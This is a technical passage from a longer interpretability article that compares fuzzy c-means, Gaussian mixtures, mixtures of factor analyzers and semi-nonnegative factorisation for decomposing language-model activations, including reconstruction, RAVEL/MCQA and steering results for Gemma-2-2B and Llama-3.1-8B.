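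$$\sum_n\sum_k u_{nk}^{\,q}\,\|x_n-m_k\|^2, \qquad u_{nk} = \frac{\|x_n-m_k\|^{-2/(q-1)}}{\sum_j \|x_n-m_j\|^{-2/(q-1)}}.$$

The user chooses *q*, which must be greater than 1. Cannon and colleagues knew of no theoretical basis for choosing it and said it usually ranges from 1.1 to 5. Blömer, Brauer and Bujna (2015) explain in *Complexity and Approximation of the Fuzzy K-Means Problem* that setting *q* to 1 would give k-means, and that increasing it without limit makes all the weights equal and moves every centre to the mean of the data. They also show that the standard algorithm can end in a solution arbitrarily worse than the best one.

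With *q* = 2, the weights are inversely proportional to squared distance. The activation at 1, with centres at 0 and 4, gets weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Doubling all the distances leaves these weights unchanged because they depend only on the ratio of the distances. In a mixture whose variance stays at 1, the same doubling raises the odds from 55 to 1 to about 9 million to 1. A fuzzy weight therefore measures relative closeness, and reading it as a probability would be a mistake.

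### Two features at once

Suppose that *a* and *b* are perpendicular feature directions of length 1, and that a mixture has two equally probable spherical components with the same variance, one centred on *a* and the other on *b*. The activation *a* + *b*, in which both features are fully present, is at distance 1 from each centre, so both responsibilities are 0.5, whatever the variance.

If each mean is weighted by its responsibility, the reconstruction is

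$$0.5\,a + 0.5\,b = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

This reconstruction has the right direction but only half the length. Its squared error is 0.5, a quarter of the activation's squared length of 2. K-means would have to choose either *a* or *b*, with a squared error of 1. The soft reconstruction is more accurate because it averages the two options, but the model still can't represent both features being present. The equal weights are the probabilities that the activation came from each cluster, not the amounts of each feature in it.

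Other activations show that the weights don't measure strength. For an activation $s_a a + s_b b$, the odds between the components simplify to

$$\frac{r_a}{r_b} = \exp\!\left(\frac{s_a-s_b}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

so only the difference between the strengths matters. The activations 0, *a* + *b* and 10*a* + 10*b* all get weights of 0.5 and 0.5, although neither feature is present in the first and both are very strong in the last. Similarly, *a* and 3*a* + 2*b* get the same weights. If the variance is 0.1, the odds in both cases are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of *a*, so the responsibility for *b* is almost zero even where *b* is present with strength 2.

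Fuzzy c-means has the same problem, because its weights for *a* + *b* are also 0.5 and 0.5, and weights that sum to one can only produce a reconstruction between the centres. A third component centred on *a* + *b* would work, but the number of components would multiply with each additional feature, as the number of clusters does for k-means. A code whose non-negative strengths can have any sum could give *a* and *b* each a strength of 1 and reproduce the activation exactly.

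Equal responsibilities for a "French" component and a "legal" component mean that an activation is about equally plausible under either one. They aren't evidence that it represents French legal text. The text might well be both French and legal, but checking that requires another method, such as measuring the activation along each feature's direction.

### Why the weights become nearly hard

The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. Suppose that an activation's squared distances from two component means differ by only 1% of the variance per coordinate. Over all the coordinates, the difference is

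$$2304 \times 0.01\,\sigma^2 = 23.04\,\sigma^2,$$

and the odds are $e^{23.04/2} = e^{11.52}$, or about 100,000 to 1. In two dimensions, the same 1% per coordinate would give odds of 1.01 to 1. Each coordinate multiplies the odds by a factor only slightly above 1, but there are 2,304 of them.

The components don't have to be far apart for this to happen. An activation drawn from a spherical component is typically about 48*σ* from its own mean, because $\sqrt{2304} = 48$. If the other mean is just 4.8*σ* from the first, the squared distances from the activation to the two means differ by $23.04\,\sigma^2$ on average. The activation is then almost as close to the other mean as to its own, yet the model assigns nearly all the probability to one component.

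For this reason, Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, kept only the most probable component for each data point when training another layer of their model. *Is √d Separation Necessary for Gradient EM to Learn Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that for suitably separated components, the gap in squared distances grows almost in proportion to *d*, and responsibilities become hard up to an exponentially small error. Its bound on that error is useful only for enormous *d* and gives no guarantee at *d* = 2,304, so the direct calculation is a better guide here.

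Much of this certainty may be false, because a spherical model treats every coordinate as independent evidence, while the coordinates of real activations are correlated. If they came in groups of 20 near-copies, the true exponent would be about 0.58 instead of 11.52, and the odds would be 1.8 to 1 instead of 100,000 to 1. A model with the right covariance would account for the correlations. The odds also assume that one of the components produced the activation, so an activation unlike any of them can still receive a responsibility close to 1.

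Fuzzy c-means does the opposite, giving the two clusters nearly equal weights. Squared distances of about $2304\,\sigma^2$ and $2327\,\sigma^2$ have a ratio of 1.01, which gives weights of 0.502 and 0.498 when *q* is 2, and 0.52 and 0.48 even when *q* is 1.1. Every centre then becomes an average over almost the whole data set, so the centres tend to drift towards its mean. Choosing *q* much closer to 1 would prevent this, but the method would then be practically k-means.

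### Choosing a covariance

The form of the covariance matrix determines what shapes the components can have and how many parameters to estimate. A full covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 free entries. A low-rank covariance with a diagonal added has the form $W_kW_k^\top + \Psi_k$, where $W_k$ has *R* columns and $\Psi_k$ is diagonal, so it has about *d*(*R* + 1) parameters. The counts below use *d* = 2,304 and *R* = 10 and exclude the means.

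| Covariance | Shape of a component | Numbers per component | 1,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | ball | 1 | 1,000 |
| Diagonal | ellipsoid along the coordinate axes | 2,304 | 2.3 million |
| Low-rank plus diagonal | ellipsoid with up to ten freely chosen long directions | 25,344 | 25 million |
| Full | any ellipsoid | 2,655,360 | 2.7 billion |

A thousand full covariance matrices contain about as many numbers as Gemma-2-2B has parameters. Each matrix also needs at least 2,305 activations in its cluster to have full rank, because *n* points vary in at most *n* − 1 independent directions around their mean. The clusters in the Pythia-70M experiment had as few as six members on average, and six activations would give a covariance matrix of rank at most five, out of a possible 512.

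A diagonal covariance takes much less computation than a full one but assumes that the coordinates vary independently within a component. That is hard to justify in the residual stream, whose axes have no special status. A low-rank covariance can capture correlations in any direction with a moderate amount of computation, and Shafran and colleagues used it to fit mixtures of factor analyzers to language model activations.

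The remaining option is to reduce the dimensions first. *Model-based clustering in very high dimensions via adaptive projections* (2019) projects the data into a smaller space and fits a mixture with full covariances there. With 50 dimensions, each covariance has only 1,275 free entries. The projection may discard a rare feature that contributes little variance, so it is worth checking which features remain.

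### When the fit goes wrong

Unlike k-means, maximum likelihood lets a component collapse onto a single activation. If the component's mean sits on that activation, shrinking its variance raises the density there without limit. In 2,304 dimensions, halving the standard deviation multiplies the density at the mean by $2^{2304}$, a number with almost 700 digits. When a component collapses, its $n_k$ is close to 1, its variance is near zero, and the training likelihood jumps suddenly while the held-out likelihood doesn't. The usual remedy is a lower limit on the variance. In their theoretical analysis, Park and colleagues keep all the covariance eigenvalues (the variances along each component's main axes) between two positive bounds and the component probabilities away from zero.

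A covariance can also become singular, meaning that it has no variance in some direction, without the whole component collapsing. This happens whenever a component with a full covariance has too few members. Software then fails to invert the matrix or reports eigenvalues at or near zero. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, but if most directions get their variance from that constant, a simpler covariance or fewer components would better reflect what can be estimated from the data.

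A similar-looking error is purely numerical. The Gaussian density in 2,304 dimensions includes a factor of about $10^{-920}$, which rounds to zero in standard floating-point arithmetic, so the responsibilities become 0/0. Programs avoid this by working with logarithms and subtracting the largest one before exponentiating.

Poor starts are harder to detect because the algorithm finishes normally. Different starting points can lead to different local optima, so likelihoods and clusters that change from run to run are a sign of trouble. The starting variance matters too. Felix Arredondo and colleagues show that if the fixed variance of equal spherical components exceeds the data's variance in every direction, putting all the centroids at the overall mean is a local optimum. Components with nearly identical means are a sign of this problem. Their remedy, deterministic annealing, starts with a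 high variance and lowers it gradually, so that the clusters separate in stages. It removed the dependence on the starting point in fifteen of their sixteen data sets. A more common choice, which takes less computation, is to start from k-means centroids, as Shafran and colleagues did, although this can carry over k-means' mistakes.

EM can be easier to initialize in high dimensions. Dasgupta and Schulman (2007), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of EM for Mixtures of Separated, Spherical Gaussians*, prove that two rounds of a variant of EM accurately learn well-separated spherical components when *d* is much larger than ln *K*, which is less than 10 even for 16,000 components. Dasgupta (2013), in *A Two-Round Variant of EM for Gaussian Mixtures*, contrasts this with simulations in one dimension, where EM converges very slowly. But language model activations are far from spherical, and nobody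 knows in advance how well separated their clusters are.

A starting point can even produce structure that isn't in the data. *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024) finds that when a mixture is fitted to pure noise, the estimated means come to resemble the templates used as starting points, with both soft and hard assignment. If someone starts a component at the average activation for French text and the fitted component still looks French, that is weak evidence of a French cluster. The evidence would be stronger if the component also appeared from unrelated starting points.

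### What a mixture still adds

Since the responsibilities are usually nearly hard, a mixture improves on k-means mainly through the shapes of its components. K-means always puts a flat boundary halfway between two centroids, while a mixture can represent a tight cluster inside a broad one. Suppose two equally probable components on a line both have a mean of 0, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 100. The narrow component is more probable within about 2.2 of the centre, and the broad one is more probable everywhere else. A tight cluster for one token inside a broad cluster for a topic might look like this, and k-means could not separate the two by their centroids.

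A mixture also gives a likelihood for held-out activations, which helps in choosing *K* and the covariance type. Adding clusters to k-means usually keeps reducing reconstruction error, even on new data, because the centroids cover the space more finely. But the held-out likelihood of a mixture can fall when the model becomes too complex. In experiments on small images of faces, for example, Tang and colleagues found that a mixture with five times as many parameters began to overfit as training continued. However, the likelihood measures how well the mixture describes the density of the data, not how many features there are. A single curved cluster may need several Gaussians to cover it, and using them will raise the likelihood.

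The density *p*(*x*) can flag unusual inputs, which responsibilities can't do because they always sum to one. For a spherical component in 2,304 dimensions, the squared distance from the mean is typically $2304\,\sigma^2$, with a standard deviation of about $68\,\sigma^2$. An activation at a squared distance of $2700\,\sigma^2$ from its nearest mean is almost six standard deviations above the typical value, even if its responsibility for that component is 99.99%. A check for unusual inputs should also look for activations much closer to a mean than normal. Checking for low density would miss them, because the density is highest at the mean, where almost no real activations lie.

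## Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) is a Gaussian mixture with low-rank covariances, so each component is a cloud that is long in a few directions of its own and thin in the others. It describes an activation by the region that contains it and its position along that region's long directions, whereas k-means gives only the region. Shafran and colleagues fitted MFAs to two language models and, as far as they know, were the first to do so.

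### The model

Factor analysis comes from psychology, where it uses a few underlying factors to explain the correlations among many measurements. For example, if people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, a single factor for verbal ability might explain why.

An MFA does this separately in each region. To generate an activation, it picks region *k* with probability $\pi_k$, draws *R* coordinates *z* from a standard normal distribution, and computes

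$$x = m_k + W_k z + \varepsilon.$$

Here $m_k$ is the region's centroid. The *R* columns of the matrix $W_k$ are its loadings, and each loading gives the change in the activation when one coordinate increases by 1. The last term is noise, independent in every dimension, with its variances in a diagonal matrix Ψ. The density over all regions is

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(x \mid m_k,\; W_kW_k^\top + \Psi\right).$$

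Tang and colleagues describe a version in which each component has its own noise matrix, while Shafran and colleagues use one matrix for all components. With a shared matrix, a component can't collapse onto a single activation unless the noise shrinks for every other component too. But sharing also means that tight and loose components can differ in spread only along their loadings.

For a given activation and region, the estimated coordinates are

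$$\hat z_k = \left(I + W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k\right)^{-1} W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-m_k).$$

The right-hand part compares the activation's deviation from the centroid with each loading, and gives noisy dimensions less weight. The bracket corrects for the lengths of the loadings and for any overlap between them. The identity matrix inside it pulls the coordinates towards zero, since part of any deviation is probably noise. The reconstruction combines the regions according to their responsibilities:

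$$\hat x = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x)\left(m_k + W_k\hat z_k\right).$$

Since one responsibility is usually close to 1, the sum is in practice one centroid plus one offset.

### Decomposing an activation by hand

Suppose the plane has two equally probable regions, each with one loading, and the noise has variance 1 in both dimensions. Region A has centroid (6, 1) and loading (2, 2). Region B has centroid (8, 2) and loading (2, −2). The activation is (11, 5).

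K-means would assign the point to B, whose centroid is 4.2 away, rather than A, whose centroid is 6.4 away. The MFA also accounts for the direction of the deviation. The deviation from A's centroid is (5, 4), which splits into (4.5, 4.5) along the loading and (0.5, −0.5) across it. The variance is 9 along the loading (8 from the loading and 1 from the noise) and 1 across it. Dividing each squared length by its variance gives 40.5/9 + 0.5/1 = 5. The deviation from B's centroid is (3, 3), which lies entirely across B's loading, so the same calculation gives 18. The odds in favour of A are $e^{(18-5)/2}$, or about 665 to 1.

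The coordinate within A is

$$\hat z = \frac{2\cdot5+2\cdot4}{1+8} = 2,$$

so the reconstruction is (6, 1) + 2 × (2, 2) = (10, 5), with a squared error of 1. K-means would have returned (8, 2), with a squared error of 18. The closest point on A's line is actually (10.5, 5.5), but the model stops slightly short of it because it attributes some of the deviation to noise.

### Why single axes have no fixed meaning

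The coordinate in this example is unambiguous apart from its sign because there is only one loading, but with two or more, the individual loadings become arbitrary. Suppose we replace a region's loadings $w_1$ and $w_2$ with $a = (w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (w_2-w_1)/\sqrt2$. An activation with coordinates (2, 0) on the old loadings has coordinates (1.41, −1.41) on the new ones, but its offset from the centroid is still $2w_1$.

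In general, for any rotation matrix *Q*,

$$(W_kQ)(W_kQ)^\top = W_kQQ^\top W_k^\top = W_kW_k^\top.$$

The covariance stays the same, and so does the probability of every activation. Both sets of loadings therefore fit the data equally well, so two runs could return different loadings for the same region.

Rotating the loadings changes neither the subspace they span nor the distances between activations' coordinates. It is therefore meaningful to say that two activations are close together within a region, but not that one has a high value on the third loading. Ordering the axes by variance, as PCA does, fixes them, but the direction with the most variance need not correspond to any one concept.

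### Training and size

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The layers are about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. Every region has ten loadings. The training went as follows:

1. Run k-means on a random sample of 4 million activations and use its centroids as the starting values of $m_k$.
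2. Give all regions the same probability, fill the loadings with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and set every noise variance to 1.
3. Lower the average of −log *p*(*x*) by gradient descent on batches of activations, adjusting the centroids, loadings, noise and probabilities together.

The training data were 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text. Each region's covariance is low-rank plus diagonal, so its density in Gemma can be computed by inverting a 10 × 10 matrix and dividing by the noise variances, instead of inverting the full 2,304 × 2,304 covariance matrix.

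For Gemma, each region has one centroid and ten loadings of 2,304 numbers each. With 8,000 regions, that makes

$$8{,}000 \times 11 \times 2{,}304 \approx 203\ \text{million}$$

numbers. The noise variances and region probabilities add only about 10,000. The SAE that Shafran and colleagues used for comparison on Gemma has about 65,000 latents, and therefore about 300 million numbers in its encoder and decoder.

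A mixture of factor analyzers encodes an activation in far fewer bits than an SAE. Identifying one of 8,000 regions takes 13 bits, and storing ten coordinates at 8 bits each takes another 80, for a total of 93. In the earlier comparison, an SAE with 64 active latents used about 1,100 bits and k-means used 14.

The choice of initial centroids affects both training time and the final fit. Training took 38,880 steps from random vectors, compared with 28,008 from k-means centroids, and ended with a worse likelihood and with centroids that were closer together, at an average distance of 72 instead of 108. Randomly chosen activations worked better than random vectors. Training from them took 26,136 steps and needed no k-means run, which helps with very large data sets, but the final likelihood was still worse than after k-means.

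There is less evidence for the choice of ten loadings per region. Shafran and colleagues describe it as a practical tradeoff and did not compare several values for these large models. Using the same number for every region is also a simplification, because activations in a region for one punctuation mark probably vary in fewer ways than those in a region for films.

### Broad and narrow regions

The researchers sampled 50 regions from each of the 12 MFAs and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, label each region from 25 passages with high likelihood under it. A narrow region covers one token or a fixed pattern, while a broad region covers a theme with several subtopics. In Gemma, MFAs with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones, but in Llama, most regions stayed broad even when the MFA had 32,000 of them.

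One narrow region in Gemma covers the word "developing". When the researchers added its loadings to activations one at a time, one loading made words such as "symptoms" and "leukemia" more likely, another "countries" and "nations", and a third terms from drug development. K-means with a single cluster for "developing" would discard these distinctions. A broad region in Llama covers genres of fiction, with loadings for fantasy, television series and detective stories.

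GPT-5-mini also labelled the loadings as semantic (about meaning) or syntactic (about form, such as capital letters or punctuation), using the passages with the highest and lowest coordinates. Loadings in broad regions were more often semantic, and those in narrow regions more often syntactic. These labels are less reliable than the region labels. Three people agreed perfectly on which of 29 regions were broad or narrow, but the average kappa between people on 58 loadings was only 0.29. Rotating the loadings would also change which passages are labelled. So the examples suggest that many directions within a region are interpretable, but not that the model uses these particular ones.

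Some concepts extend over several regions. In one neighbourhood, separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings together cover emotions. For 61% of the regions, at least one of the three nearest regions shared the same theme. This criterion is lenient, because 61% of regions could meet it even if only 20% of all neighbours matched. Still, a user can often find more of a concept by looking at the regions around it.

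### Reconstruction

Shafran and colleagues measured the mean squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. Errors are comparable only within a row, because activation scale differs between layers.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
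| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

An MFA with 1,000 regions does at least as well as k-means with 32,000 clusters, although it stores only 11,000 vectors. With equal numbers of regions and clusters, k-means has 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of the MFA. These results are the clearest evidence that activations within a region vary along a few main directions, and that describing this variation can be more efficient than adding clusters.

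The paper states that SAEs reconstruct better in all settings, but its figures contradict this. On layer 18 of Gemma, the largest MFA has a slightly lower error than the SAE. On layer 8 of Llama, the SAE's error is more than four times that of any MFA and about three times that of k-means with 1,000 clusters. An SAE with 131,000 latents should not have a much higher error than 1,000 centroids, so a problem with that SAE or its settings seems more likely than a layer that happens to suit clustering.

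An MFA can also fail on unfamiliar text. If an activation lies in a part of the space the training data did not cover, the model still assigns it to an existing region and reconstructs it poorly.

### How much of the decomposition is interpretable

An MFA's reconstruction has two main parts, the centroid and the offset, while an SAE's has one part for each active latent. Shafran and colleagues measured what share of the total length belongs to parts that a person can interpret. Writing $v_i$ for the parts,

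$$\text{interpretable share} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{interpretable}}\|v_i\|}{\sum_i \|v_i\|}.$$

Over 50 activations for each method, the average was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

The gap is large, but the labelling procedures differed. For an MFA's offset, graduate students compared the activation's ten nearest neighbours within the region with the ten farthest activations. They called the offset interpretable if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that was weak or absent in the farthest ones. For an SAE latent, a language model decided whether an existing written description of the latent was relevant to the passage. A latent with a bad description would therefore fail even if the passages that activate it had an obvious theme, whereas the students could find a theme by reading the passages themselves.

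The formula also favours the MFA. If a centroid has length 100 and the offset has length 20, the share is 83% even if only the centroid is interpretable. Without centring, part of the centroid's length comes from the mean that all activations share, which has nothing to do with the passage. A fairer comparison would centre the data and have the same judges read passages for both methods. The result does support the more modest conclusion that an MFA gives a person far fewer parts to read.

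### Locating variables with RAVEL and MCQA

Readable parts may still play no role in the model's computation. Shafran and colleagues tested this with two tasks from an existing benchmark. RAVEL covers attributes of an entity, such as a city's continent, country or language. MCQA uses multiple-choice questions to look for the model's internal pointer to the correct answer's position.

Both tasks involve running the model on two prompts and copying a selected part of one prompt's activation into the other's. If that part contains only the continent, the model's answer about the continent should change to match the prompt the part came from, and its other answers should stay the same.

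A supervised method called Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM) learns which of the MFA's centroids and loadings to use. The benchmark applies DBM to SAE latents in the same way. Used alone, DBM chooses among the activation's own dimensions. DAS, the strongest supervised method here, learns new directions from labelled examples. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
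|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
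| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE on every task and slightly exceeds DAS on the continent task in both models. On MCQA it scores well below DAS, and in Llama it also scores below PCA, a much simpler method.

Instead of using the large MFAs described above, Shafran and colleagues trained separate small ones on the benchmark's own training data, with 25 to 250 regions and 10 to 50 loadings per region, and reported the best combination. The SAEs were trained on general text. An MFA trained only on prompts about cities has a much easier task, because the attributes of cities are probably among the main things that vary in its data. The table is therefore stronger evidence that MFAs can isolate variables in a narrow data set than that they generally do this better than SAEs.

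The researchers then restricted DBM to centroids to find out where the variables were. In Gemma, the RAVEL scores hardly changed (86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country). On MCQA, the score fell from 80% to 39%. The pointer to the correct answer in this MFA therefore depends on the position within a region, which k-means would discard.

Another test used a single factor analyzer of the same rank in place of the mixture, leaving only one region. It matched the full MFA on RAVEL but reached only about 35% on MCQA in both models. Either centroids or directions are therefore enough for RAVEL, so the results don't show that the model stores continents as regions.

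Shafran and colleagues take the MCQA result as support for dividing the space into regions. But PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and it scored 78% on Gemma and 74% on Llama. The single factor analyzer may have failed because it had too few directions, not because those directions were global.

### Steering

An MFA offers two ways to change an activation while the model runs. One moves it part of the way to a centroid, and the other adds an offset within the region's subspace:

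$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,m_k, \qquad x' = x + W_k v.$$

Here *α* lies between 0 and 1, and *v* contains the chosen coordinates. For the main comparison, Shafran and colleagues used only centroids. They generated eight continuations of the prompt "I think that" at each of several strengths. Following AxBench, a steering benchmark, they had a language model rate each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best-performing strength.

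One evaluation compared 250 random MFA centroids per layer with 250 SAE latents and with difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about the concept. On Gemma, the median score for MFAs was roughly twice that of the other methods. On Llama it was about a third higher, with an exception at layer 8 that lowered the average. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

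The doubling is less impressive than it sounds. In a preliminary test on one layer of Gemma with 100 centroids and 100 latents, the mean final scores were 0.24 for the MFA and 0.195 for the SAE, out of a possible 2. Most centroids and latents steered the model weakly. The concept descriptions for the MFA and the SAE also came from different sources, so a poor description of an SAE latent could again lower its score.

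The advantage of MFAs came from expressing the concept more strongly, but their text was somewhat less fluent. On Gemma, their average fluency was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.97 to 1.01 for SAEs, difference-in-means and prompting, which asks the model for the concept. On Llama, it was 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.94 to 1.00 for the other methods. Fluency probably fell because moving an activation halfway to a centroid halves its difference from the centroid, and that difference includes information about the sentence so far.

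MFAs had mixed results against ReFT-r1, which learns an intervention from labelled examples. On Gemma, MFAs matched both ReFT-r1 and prompting in expressing the concept, but produced less fluent text than either. On the later Llama layer, they produced more fluent text than ReFT-r1, which scored only 0.86. Someone who knows which concept to promote and can describe it would probably do better with a prompt. MFAs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has named in advance.

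In the preliminary test, adding a centroid to the activation, as one would add an SAE direction, also worked much worse than moving the activation towards the centroid (mean score 0.12 versus 0.24). A centroid is a location, and adding it to an activation that is already far from the origin can produce a point where no real activations lie.

### Do SAEs capture curved concepts?

The case for MFAs depends partly on whether SAEs handle multidimensional concepts badly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B. A concept manifold is the curved line or surface that activations follow as a concept varies continuously. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving activations gradually from the Wednesday centroid to the Thursday centroid changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape has some effect on behaviour.

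An SAE could represent such a loop in several ways. It could use the same two or three latents for every day, with strengths that vary around the loop, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It could give each day its own latent, breaking the loop into separate pieces. Or, in what they call dilution, many latents could respond to overlapping parts of the loop, with no small group accounting for all of it.

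They trained five types of SAE and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the selected latents reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving long after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. Along the line of years, for instance, most of the SAEs had some latents that activated every ten years, corresponding to the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

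The training objective doesn't rule out an SAE capturing a manifold. On artificial data with known manifolds, a TopK SAE captured them best with about four active latents. The theory behind the study also gives a sufficient condition for capture, which applies when a manifold lies in *k* dimensions and *k* latents span them. An ideal sparse decoder will find those latents if the reconstruction is accurate enough and every two dictionary directions have a cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. For a flat loop, where $k=2$, that limit is 1/3, and an SAE with several latents for neighbouring parts of the loop can easily exceed it.

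An MFA can model a flat loop with one region, using a centroid in the middle and two loadings for the plane, or it can cover the loop with several regions. On a circle of radius 1, six regions would each cover a 60-degree arc, and a straight line through the ends of an arc would stay within about 0.13 of it. A k-means centroid in the middle of the arc would be 0.52 from its ends.

MFAs can also split a concept into pieces, since the emotions neighbourhood consists of several regions. These pieces are easier to regroup than SAE latents because neighbouring parts of a concept have nearby centroids. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity between SAE directions was a poor guide to which latents belong to the same manifold, and they consider grouping latents afterwards possible but unreliable. Goodfire, the company where many of them work, still regards SAEs as useful for decomposing activations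 but doubts that grouping latents is the most efficient way to find manifolds.

This evidence for MFAs is not conclusive. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds, such as one for the day and one for the temperature. An MFA assigns the whole sum to one region, so activations for the same day may fall in many regions, depending on what else they represent.

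### Features shared across regions

In the earlier example with ten colours, two languages and five grammatical roles, k-means needed 100 clusters to reproduce every combination. An MFA can use ten regions, one per colour, each with its own five loadings. Within a colour, the two languages differ along one direction and the five roles vary in four dimensions.

| Code | Vectors for three features | After adding a fourth with ten values |
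|---|---|---|
| Sum of feature vectors | 17 | 27 |
| MFA with one region per colour | 60 | 150 |
| K-means | 100 | 1,000 |

The fourth feature adds nine loadings to each region, but the number of regions stays at ten. The main advantage over a code with one active latent is that the lighter features become continuous variation within the chosen region instead of multiplying the number of regions.

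But the direction from English to French is the same in all ten regions, and the MFA must learn it separately in each, from a tenth of the data. The fitted model doesn't identify the ten copies as the same feature. Since the axes are arbitrary, the direction may not match a single loading in any region. Real MFAs probably duplicate many features in this way. Shafran and colleagues found directions for letter case and punctuation within regions, and those distinctions apply to almost any topic.

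Tang and colleagues' deep mixture of factor analyzers reduces the repetition. It first fits an ordinary MFA, then fits a second, smaller MFA to the coordinates within each region. Sub-regions share the loadings of the region above them. Suppose a deep model of Gemma has 1,000 regions of rank 10, each divided into eight sub-regions, and every sub-region has five loadings of its own. It would need about 26 million numbers if all regions shared one noise matrix, while a flat MFA with 8,000 regions would need 203 million. On the face images where a flat mixture overfit, the deep version kept improving on validation data. However, top-level regions don't share loadings with each other, so the deep version could still learn the difference between English and French up to a thousand times.

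## Codes that let several clusters be active together

If several clusters could be active at once, a single cluster for French could combine with any colour, and a method would not have to learn French again in every region. Several methods from statistics and signal processing allow this by keeping the general form of k-means but relaxing its rule that each activation gets one cluster with a coefficient of 1. Each change has a drawback, usually that the code is harder to read or compute.

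### Loosening the rule

In the notation of dictionary learning, k-means approximates the activations *X* by a product *DA*, where each column of *A* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) presents other methods as the same product with different constraints. PCA requires the columns of *D* to be perpendicular and of length 1. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative entries in either matrix.

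Suppose *D* contains only two feature directions, *a* and *b*, which are perpendicular and have length 1. The table gives the code for each of two activations under four rules.

| Method | Coefficients allowed | Code for 3*a* + *b* | Code for 3*a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | a single 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Codebook with two active codes | two 1s | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | any numbers from 0 up | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
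| K-SVD | a few numbers of either sign | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |

K-means drops *b* from both activations, while the codebook includes it in both, whatever its strength or sign. Only K-SVD reproduces both activations exactly, but its negative coefficient is hard to interpret. If *b* stands for French, a coefficient of −1 could mean the text is English, or could just correct for an error elsewhere in the sum.

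### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

Ordinary NMF needs data without negative entries, but activations have many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that removing them by preprocessing may distort the structure of the space. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF), which Ding, Li and Jordan introduced in 2010, requires only the coefficients in *A* to be non-negative, so each feature is either absent or present in a positive amount.

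Like k-means, the algorithm alternates between the dictionary and the codes:

1. With *A* fixed, find the best *D* by least squares, $D = XA^\top(AA^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where *λ* is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.
2. With *D* fixed, multiply each entry of *A* by a non-negative factor:

$$A \leftarrow A \odot \sqrt{\frac{[D^\top X]_+ + [D^\top D]_-A}{[D^\top X]_- + [D^\top D]_+A}}.$$

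$[\cdot]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and $[\cdot]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The multiplication ⊙, the division and the square root work entry by entry. If each column of *A* held a single 1 and *λ* were zero, the first step would return the cluster means, as in k-means.

When the activation is *a* + *b* and the dictionary is fixed at *a* and *b*, the second step replaces each coefficient with its square root. Starting values of 0.25 and 4 become 0.5 and 2, then 0.71 and 1.41, and both approach 1. The code therefore recovers both features at full strength, whereas the responsibilities of a Gaussian mixture stay at 0.5 each. A coefficient that starts at zero stays at zero, so the starting values must be positive.

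The method no longer assigns each activation to a single cluster, and by itself it doesn't limit how many latents are active. More than one dictionary may also fit the data equally well. For example, every non-negative mixture of *a* and *b* is also a non-negative mixture of *a* − *b*/2 and *b* − *a*/2. Representing *a* takes one active latent in the first dictionary but two in the second, with coefficients of about 1.33 and 0.67. Preferring sparse codes would favor the first dictionary, and *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients for this purpose.

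### Features built from neurons

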